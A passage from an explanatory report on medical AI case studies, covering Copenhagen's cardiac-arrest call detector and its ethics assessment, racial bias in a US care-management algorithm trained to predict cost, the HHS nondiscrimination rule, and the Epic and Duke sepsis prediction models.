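| Human agency and oversight | Keeping people's role in decisions | Whether dispatchers should follow alerts or may reject them; whose consent the trial needed |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reliability and security | Harm from false alarms; cyberattacks; doubt about whether the authorities had assessed the system's safety |
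| Privacy and data governance | Protecting personal data and controlling access to it | Who can identify a caller from the stored data |
| Transparency | Decisions that people can trace and understand | Alerts that nobody can interpret |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding bias and involving the people affected | Training data with too little variety in language and accent; trials without a diverse group of patients or dispatchers |
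| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on society and the environment | Whether the system is useful enough to justify running it |
| Accountability | Clear responsibility, audits and redress | None |

The last row is surprising, because Zicari and colleagues discuss accountability at length elsewhere in the paper. They found it hard to separate from legal liability and had decided not to assess whether the system complied with the law, which may be why they listed no issues under it. They also listed none under traceability, a sub-requirement of transparency. They put their complaint about unexplained value judgements in the design under explainability, together with the complaint about unexplained alerts. To fix both, a service would have to change the display and, separately, write down the reasons for the threshold.

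### Explanations, language and responsibility

Dispatchers could not tell what had set off an alert. Zicari and colleagues suspected that a lack of trust was behind the trial's result, and they thought the unexplained alerts might have contributed to it. They recommended adding approximate explanations of individual alerts. They also pointed out that callers did not know an AI system was listening.

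At a workshop, the team heard that the system missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. It often worked with other languages, but nobody could explain why it failed on some calls. Some dispatchers speak English or German, so the software handled a narrower range of callers than the people it was meant to help. Zicari and colleagues recommended retraining the system on a more representative set of calls, or warning dispatchers when a call was unlike those in its training data.

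That is a serious finding, but nobody has measured the effect. The 2019 study breaks down its results by the patient's sex and the caller's access to the patient, but not by language. Its figures can be used to check two of the assessors' other concerns. They suspected a bias towards older men, but the model recognised 85% of the arrests in men and 83% of those in women, which is little sign of a difference between the sexes. They had also heard that the model did worse when the caller was not with the patient. It recognised 87% of arrests when the caller was at the patient's side, but only 43% (19 of 44) when the caller could not reach the patient. Dispatchers recognised 25% (11) of those 44, so the model still did better than they did in the group where it performed worst. A similar count by language would show whether it also does better than dispatchers for people who do not speak Danish.

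Zicari and colleagues describe the dispatcher as ultimately liable. A dispatcher who ignores a correct alert will have to explain why, but the alert comes with no information to base an explanation on. The assessors also considered requiring dispatchers to follow alerts, since the model's higher sensitivity would probably save more lives. That would mean giving up human control of the decision, and they left the conflict unresolved.

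The emergency service, Corti and whoever oversees the system might be liable for an error, as well as the dispatcher. An injured person would struggle to prove that the software was defective, because the proof would depend on details that only Corti has. According to the Copenhagen team, the software had no European certification as a medical device, and the assessors advised the team to ask the authorities whether it needed one.

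### What the assessors could not see

Zicari and colleagues left Corti out of the assessment to avoid a conflict of interest, had no direct contact with it, and signed no confidentiality agreement. As a result, they could publish what they liked but could not see how the software worked. Corti has published the general principles of its model with results from other data, but not the details of the version used in Copenhagen. The assessors received an anonymised dataset from the trial, without audio, and used it to reproduce the published results. This confirmed the calculations but did not show how the model worked.

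The assessors also applied their rule about conflicts of interest unevenly. Blomberg and Christensen, who ran the project in Copenhagen, co-wrote the assessment. The abstract describes the team as independent, but the body of the paper describes a self-assessment that independent experts carried out with the project's owner. Including the owner was sensible, because only the owner could have told the assessors about the buses and chairs. But Corti's engineers could have contributed too, if the assessors had declared the company's interest and treated its answers with caution.

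Their absence probably led to mistakes. The recommendation on explanations suggests telling dispatchers about a caller's tone of voice or breath sounds, but the final version of the software ignores both. The paper also says in one place that dispatchers helped design the alert in several workshops, and in another that they had no part in designing the system.

The last step of the assessment was verification, in which the team would check the claims made for the system, rank the issues by urgency and revise the list. Zicari and colleagues left this step to a later paper and published five preliminary recommendations, which the emergency service did not have to follow. They conclude that independent experts should be able to assess a system before it is deployed. Their own assessment came after deployment, when the main design decisions were already several years old.

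Assessors have since used the method in cases on skin tumours, lung damage from COVID-19 and the mapping of Dutch heathland, according to the *Z-Inspection®* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

### Whether dispatchers need explanations

*To explain or not to explain?* by Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) follows up one issue from the assessment. It describes two possible futures for the Copenhagen system, one where it remains a black box and one where it explains its alerts. Blomberg and Christensen are again among the authors.

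People who favour validation alone argue that clinicians care more about whether information is reliable than about how it was produced. If a good trial shows that an alert helps, the dispatcher doesn't need to know which words caused it. Explanations can also do harm. For a neural network, they usually come from a second, simpler model that approximates the network, and the approximation may be wrong. Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that explanations may not make people more likely to follow a system's predictions, and can make it harder to notice the wrong ones. A company could also design explanations that reassure users by leaving out what matters.

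But dispatchers are reluctant to rely on the system until a trial shows that it helps, and a trial can show that only if they rely on it. Amann and colleagues suggest training dispatchers properly with the evidence available so far. They also want the software tested on all the dialects and accents in Denmark, and want it to detect dialects it can't process, alert the dispatcher and make no prediction.

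The argument for explaining alerts is that without an explanation, a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only obey it or ignore it. Amann and colleagues propose highlighting the words that influenced the alert most, which existing techniques can do without access to Corti's model. If a caller said early on that her husband had "gone grey" and the dispatcher thought nothing of it, seeing the phrase highlighted might make the dispatcher reconsider. It might also reveal that the speech recogniser had misheard her. The highlighting would have to be clear at a glance, because the dispatcher is in the middle of an emergency call.

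Amann and colleagues go too far in arguing that the system doesn't really support a decision unless its alerts come with an explanation. According to Zicari and colleagues, dispatchers who saw an alert were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. The answers give the dispatcher new evidence, which they can use without knowing anything about the software. In the 2014 calls, dispatchers had failed to address consciousness in 13% of the arrests that only the model detected, compared with 4% of those they recognised themselves. An alert without an explanation could help with calls like these. It would help less with the other 87%, in which the dispatcher had addressed consciousness and still missed the arrest.

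It is also uncertain whether the lack of explanations had much effect on the trial's result. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, finds this plausible but notes that no study has investigated why dispatchers disregarded the alerts. This admission carries more weight because Hildt took part in the original assessment. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, offer two other possible explanations: there were too many false alarms, or Copenhagen's dispatchers were already so good that there was little room for improvement. Two of these authors work for Corti, which has an obvious interest in the second explanation, but the 90.5% recognition rate in the control group supports it.

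The number of false alarms alone could explain the distrust. If the 65 or so dispatchers shared the alerts equally, each saw about 40 during the trial, roughly one every 12 days, and about 33 of those were false. That is probably too few to tire the dispatchers, but enough for them to learn that the alert is usually wrong.

Each of these causes has a different remedy. If the problem is false alarms, the service should raise the threshold or improve the model. If dispatchers cannot tell good alerts from bad ones, highlighting the important words might help. If dispatchers were already recognising almost as many arrests as they could, the system should concentrate on the calls they find hardest, such as those where the caller cannot reach the patient. An experiment could compare plain alerts with alerts that highlight the important words, and count both the arrests recognised and the ambulances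 sent unnecessarily.

That experiment would itself be a form of validation, so the case for validation is stronger than the case for explanation. Explanations change how people use a system, so whether they make it work better has to be tested. Amann and colleagues agree that a system with explanations still needs clinical trials.

### After the trial

The system was in use as permanent decision support by the time Region Hovedstaden published a catalogue of its AI projects, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021). The catalogue's entry on the system is titled, in translation, "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". In it, Freddy Lippert, the director of the emergency service and a co-author of both clinical papers, says that the system makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. The entry adds that international journals have published the results. It does not mention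 that the alerts produced no significant increase in the share of arrests that dispatchers recognised in the trial, or that nobody had measured survival.

In February 2022, Amann and colleagues still described the system as in use and explanations as hypothetical, so the assessors' first recommendation had not yet changed the product. It is unclear whether Copenhagen's dispatchers see the alerts today. The Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry's annual report for 2023, on sundhed.dk, lists AI, video and better feedback for staff as ways to improve recognition of cardiac arrest on 112 calls.

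Corti has taken the technology to other languages and illnesses. The European Emergency Number Association's *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence* describes a pilot that produced preliminary models for French and Italian, and concludes that they needed more and better training data. Another project worked with Corti to train a model to recognise strokes. On calls to the Copenhagen region's 1813 health line, the model recognised 63% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for the staff, according to Præhospitalt Center's 2024 research report. This result, like the 2019 one for cardiac arrest, compares the model with the staff. A service thinking of buying the model would also need to know whether staff do better with its help.

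Publication of the trial has not stopped people from confusing the two questions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a trial of 169,049 calls that "further validated" real-time support. The review gives the recognition rates of 93.1% and 90.5% but omits the P value and the fact that the comparison rests on 654 calls.

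## A US care-management algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs

US health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one hospital's records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They traced the gap to the algorithm's training. The developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care over the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need.

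Care-management programmes give people with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. They are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a tool they describe as one of the largest and most typical, but they do not name it.

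### How the researchers compared patients

The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. All had insurance and were primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

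The researchers used each patient's insurance claims and medical record to compare the model's predictions with how ill people turned out to be. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. People who see doctors less often may receive fewer diagnoses, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in mortality.

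Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. Whenever a White patient above the cut-off had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient below it, they swapped the two, stopping when the next pair was equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The proportion of Black patients who would get help is a separate measure, which by a rough calculation would rise from about 4.5% to about 12%. The simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient became, information that isn't available when a model makes its prediction. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients. Some White patients below the cut-off were presumably sicker than some above it, but the simulation never moved them up. The 46.5% is therefore more useful as a measure of the size of the gap than as a forecast of what a corrected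 product would do.

### Two equally ill patients

Carol, who is White, and Denise, who is Black, are hypothetical patients. Both are 58 and have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $8,800 a year. Denise loses pay when she takes time off and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she skips most specialist visits, and her care costs $7,000. Among real patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients.

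The model receives last year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It has no information about race. It predicts that Carol will cost $8,800 next year and Denise $7,000, and both predictions turn out exactly right. The programme enrols everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, so Carol gets a nurse and Denise does not.

If each further condition adds $1,800 a year, Denise would need a fifth condition to get the same score as Carol. The real patients at the 97th percentile also differed by one condition.

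Now suppose the developer keeps the claims data but trains the model to predict how many of a patient's chronic conditions will flare up next year. The model predicts the same number for both women, so they have equal priority for a place.

Denise's low spending was enough for the first model to disadvantage her without inferring her race. The model would also have passed over a White patient with the same job and bus journey. The racial gap appears because such obstacles affect Black patients more often. Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, work and childcare among the possible causes, along with distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

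Black patients also had different kinds of costs, with less of the money going to surgery and specialists and more to emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern is consistent with people getting care late.

### Why a test on cost found nothing wrong

Calibration is a common test of a risk score. In its version for fairness, patients with the same score should have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score and Y the outcome, the condition is

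E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where E means the average. When Y is cost, the algorithm roughly meets the condition. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When Y is the number of chronic conditions, the algorithm fails.

The algorithm could not have passed the test for both cost and illness. If a group's care costs less at every level of illness, its members must be sicker than other people with the same costs. A developer could adjust the scores to reflect illness equally well for both groups, but the scores would then overstate Black patients' future costs. The earlier conflict between sensitivity and predictive value arose because two groups had different rates of illness. Here both tests use the same formula, and they disagree only because they use different outcomes for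 Y.

Demographic parity, another fairness measure, requires each group to have the same chance of selection. By that standard the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off. But Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so equal selection rates would have left out many of the sickest people.

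In *Fairness as an afterthought*, Banja, Gichoya and colleagues (2023) describe eight ways to understand fairness and argue that none suits every use of a model. They think developers and clinicians have to decide together which to use in each case. Here the product's purpose largely decides it. The algorithm was supposed to find people with complex health needs, so Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill. An insurer forecasting next year's budget could reasonably use the same model and test it on cost.

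Banja and colleagues also warn that the common strategy of removing sensitive information such as race from a model can make predictions worse, and that the model may still infer the missing information from other data. Leaving out race also does not correct a target that already reflects unequal access to care, as the care-management algorithm's target did.

### What happened when the target changed

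Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same method, excluded race and differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% when tested on records not used in training.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
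| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the models to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This increase is a more realistic estimate of what a new model could achieve than the simulation's 46.5%, because the models had to predict illness from the previous year's data.

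The model trained on illness finds fewer of the most expensive patients, so a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money might object to it. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable thing to predict for that aim, but they point to evidence that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable cost would therefore suit the financial aim better than predicting total cost, and would also select more Black patients.

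The hospital's doctors made the final decisions about most patients but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but in their own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement.

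The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure of bias, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a version that kept the same inputs and training process but predicted an index combining health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

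That result is good evidence that the target caused most of the problem and that a developer could fix it without a new statistical technique. But it came from a test, and in 2019 the researchers and the company still hoped to add the improvements to a future version. The study therefore does not show that the product on sale changed or that more Black patients got a nurse.

### What a development team would have had to do

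The developer could have ended up with this product by following industry practice. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A team following that practice would have chosen to predict cost, excluded race, confirmed that the predictions were accurate for both groups and considered the work done. An audit like AstraZeneca's, which examined procedures and did not test outputs, might have approved all of it.

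Catching the problem required asking whether cost was a good substitute for need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes that question at the design stage, with the care-management case as its example. The checklist also covers inputs that measure how much care people use. In one stroke model, for example, colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None of them is relevant to stroke, but all three appear more often in the records of people who use a lot of healthcare. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care-management algorithm to examine how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected. A count of past specialist visits helps a model predict cost partly because it reflects access to specialists, so a team that has to keep a cost target should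 be wary of using it.

The next step is to compare groups on a measure closer to need than the algorithm's target, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The team could set a testable requirement that, at any given score, Black and White patients differ by no more than 0.2 active chronic conditions on average. The 0.2 limit is an invented example, and a real team would have to defend its choice, but the algorithm would have failed this test by a wide margin.

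This test requires patients' scores, their race and a measure of health that does not depend on spending, all in records that can be linked. The hospital had all of this. The manufacturer evidently had enough data to repeat the analysis after outsiders showed it what to look for, so missing data does not explain why the problem went unnoticed. A team with less data may still be able to check for the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible targets before building a full model, and tests it on this case with 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. The records must still include the alternative targets, so the method cannot help a company that has collected only cost data.

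Obermeyer and colleagues had no confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer and took no money from it. They could not publish patients' records, but they released their code and an artificial dataset that imitates the real one, so other researchers can check how the audit worked. The team does not explain who at the company chose cost as the target, or whether anyone there had suggested another.

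### Whether such checks have become routine

The study documented one of the best-known examples of bias in medical AI. Teams that want to avoid the same mistake now have plenty of guidance, but interviews suggest that many still have no settled way to use it.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people who work on AI software, with experience across 23 countries and several industries. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy, but recognised as they talked that it also involves the data, the model's behaviour and sensitive characteristics. They described practical measures such as balancing or adding to a dataset, but teams applied these inconsistently and often failed to document fairness requirements. When fairness competed with model performance, deadlines or unfinished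 features, teams frequently gave it lower priority.

Boufaied and colleagues cite "fairly regardless of their financial background", describing how a loan system must treat applicants, as an example of a requirement that is too vague to use. A developer cannot tell from it what to measure. The care-management team could have adopted a similar requirement for patients and believed it had complied, since its cost predictions were accurate for both races.

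These interviews were not specifically about healthcare, but the medical AI developers in Fantus and colleagues' focus groups had also wanted clearer guidelines.

Subgroup testing of healthcare products has also been uneven, as with Copenhagen's detector and the chest X-ray models in Munich. The public records of approved devices cover more products, but a company may run a subgroup test without publishing it.

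It is hard to know how many algorithms need testing, and an organisation can hardly make subgroup testing routine without a list of the algorithms it uses. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), an organisation that pays for healthcare describes using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", from care management to marketing. A clinical or professional body in the same study wanted more information about which clinical algorithms were in use and whether they took account of race.

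### The US nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance reform of 2010, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online text of the regulation, defines these as any tools, automated or not, that support clinical decisions, which includes paper triage flowcharts as well as neural networks.

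The rule applies to organisations that receive HHS funding, HHS itself and the insurance exchanges set up under the Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that Medicare payments now count as federal assistance, so any provider or supplier that accepts them is included. The rule therefore covers hospitals, medical practices and insurers, but not a company that only sells them software, unless it receives HHS funding itself.

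The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains those duties. From July 2024, covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of these tools. From May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Whether an organisation's efforts are reasonable depends partly on its size and on what it could have known. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer has to do more than a small practice.

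The office's clearest example is an equation for estimating kidney function that gives different results for "Black" and "non-Black" patients. Its use has led to fewer Black patients being referred to kidney specialists or placed on transplant lists. A hospital can address the risk by switching to a newer equation that does not adjust for race.

The care-management algorithm's bias would have been much harder to catch. The algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it as a tool that needed attention. But one test the office suggests is whether a tool's output changes when its input for race or another protected characteristic changes. Denise's score would stay the same, because the model has no field for her race. To find the problem, the hospital would have had to compare how sick patients of different races were at the same score. The office does suggest auditing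 how tools perform in real use, but the rule does not require any particular step.

The general ban on discrimination is broader because it applies whatever a tool's inputs are. The office also gives the example of pulse oximeters, fingertip sensors that can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin even though they do not use race as an input. In early 2025, then, the office was considering unequal results as well as unequal inputs.

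The rule is still in force, except for some provisions about gender identity that a federal court struck down in October 2025. The section on decision support tools is not among the provisions listed in HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026). It is less certain how firmly HHS will enforce that section. The American College of Radiology warned in 2025 that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and was undergoing a major reorganisation. The office had advised hospitals to get information from vendors, but this may become harder. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the government repealed its model card requirement for certified health record software in October 2026.

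A change to another civil rights rule could matter more. In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact liability" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour and national origin. Under the old rule, a practice could be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. HHS argued that the old rule had encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid legal trouble, and said it would still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) had objected to a similar change at the Justice Department, saying it would make discriminatory effects in healthcare harder to identify and remedy.

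LeadingAge, an association of organizations that serve older people, notes that the new rule changes only the Title VI regulations. Section 1557 has its own regulation, but the Act defines the ban on racial discrimination by reference to Title VI. HHS did not explain in its announcement what the change means for decision support tools. If the department decided that section 1557 also covers only intentional discrimination, a hospital using the care-management algorithm would probably not have broken the ban, because Obermeyer and colleagues found a large disparity but no sign that anyone had meant to cause it.

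## Two hospital sepsis warning systems, from Epic and Duke

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It leads to an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. Doctors need to start treating it early with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs are vague and easy to mistake for a milder illness. "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis," the intensive care doctor Tom Valley says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

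Hospitals also have to satisfy Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Its SEP-1 measure tracks how often they complete a "bundle" of sepsis tests and treatments within three and six hours. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to possible sepsis. Hundreds use a model from Epic Systems, which supplies their record software, while Duke Health, in North Carolina, built its own.

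### What Michigan found when it tested Epic's model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, works much like the invented kidney score. It adds up weighted information from a patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

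Epic's documents for customers gave its sepsis model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but nobody had independently validated it. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had a licence for the model. Karandeep Singh, a doctor there, chaired a committee overseeing the health system's use of machine learning. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Singh became curious about companies that disclosed little about how their tools performed.

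Singh and others did so in Wong, Otles and colleagues' *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours of one another, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

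The model's AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of six, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, but raised alerts in 6,971 stays in total. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to check about eight patients for each case found. If they rechecked a patient at every alert, looking for sepsis that would develop in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case.

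For most of the 843 patients, the alert would have added little, because doctors gave them antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. The other 183 did not receive antibiotics in time. About 38 patients had alerts for each one whose treatment was late.

The model flagged 183 patients whose sepsis clinicians had missed, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. Some reports made the model look worse than it was, including Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, which says it identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. Of the 1,709 cases the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, so neither the model nor the doctors caught the remaining 680 or so in time. By that calculation, the model flagged about one in five of the patients who were treated late.

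### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It said a threshold of six would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked Epic's system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

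The alert threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on a threshold.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*) that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on a company website. This made the algorithm quite transparent to customers, but patients and outside researchers could not see the documents. Hospitals also could not tell from the formula how well the score would work on their own patients.

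The larger disagreement was about what the model should predict. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. Singh also says Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently.

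That is a fair description of the disagreement, but it doesn't make the definitions equally useful. The care-management algorithm predicted costs accurately but was poor at finding the sickest patients. Similarly, a model can predict well when doctors will treat sepsis without helping them treat it sooner.

### When a prediction should count

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The patient's score jumps at 2.15, and at 3 p.m. the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A test that counts every score before 3 p.m. would credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the alert. Researchers call this error label leakage.

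Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They looked for four signs that doctors had begun to act: orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture and a lactate test, which helps show how severe sepsis is. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

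| Scores counted | AUC | Cases caught | Patients with alerts per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | About 6 |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 12 or 13 |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | About 20 |

The last column is calculated from the positive predictive values. In the last row, about 5% of alerts were correct, so staff would have done roughly as well by picking patients at random.

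The strictest test is somewhat harsh, because the model has less information early in a stay. A doctor may also order a blood culture before diagnosing sepsis, so an alert soon afterwards could still speed up the antibiotics. But Epic had said its model was for patients who might otherwise be missed, and for them the scores before treatment matter most.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version of Epic's model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUC of 0.65, which suggests Michigan's poor result was not an exception. Results varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

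### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it to customers in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The Michigan study appeared in June 2021, so its publication cannot have prompted the project, but it may have influenced the result, because the changes fit the criticisms closely. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommends training the model on each hospital's own data and has replaced its definition of sepsis onset with a more widely accepted one.

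Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC rose from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to check about 7 to 14 patients to find each case with the old model and 4 to 8 with the new one. Two of the researchers, Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, also worked on the critical 2021 study, which makes the favourable result more convincing.

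They also compared the new model's performance across groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no major differences beyond that.

With the new version, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours of an alert. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare, so one hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. The model also gives no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the published accuracy figures.

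Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, without showing the scores to clinicians. They applied three common definitions of sepsis to 198,494 visits. With the same patients and scores, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition. A company could therefore make its model look better or worse by choosing the definition, so its accuracy figures mean little unless it also gives the definition.

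The researchers conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse when they counted only scores from before treatment. That is mostly true, and it is an improvement on the first version. But under the definition they trained the model on, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore still come from doctors already suspecting it.

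According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 still used the original.

### How Duke built Sepsis Watch

At Duke, clinicians who treated sepsis patients proposed the project in October 2015. An earlier alert system had worn staff out without improving outcomes, so the clinicians needed to decide who should receive the alerts as well as how to predict sepsis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team of doctors, nurses, statisticians, data scientists and IT leaders designed the model and the work around it together. In Duke's own records, 68% of sepsis cases occurred within 24 hours of arrival at the emergency department, so the team started in the emergency department.

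The model is a recurrent neural network, a type suited to measurements that change over time. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from information such as age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs given. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the definition of sepsis.

The article records several choices that development teams often leave unexplained. Clinical leaders prioritized positive predictive value and accepted a model that was harder to interpret, because sepsis has many causes but the treatment is largely the same. The engineers left one component out of the first version because it added little accuracy. Three months before launch, they began running the system silently on live data. The team based the alert threshold partly on its judgment that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts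 an hour, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. Zicari and colleagues had looked for this kind of justification in Copenhagen and found none.

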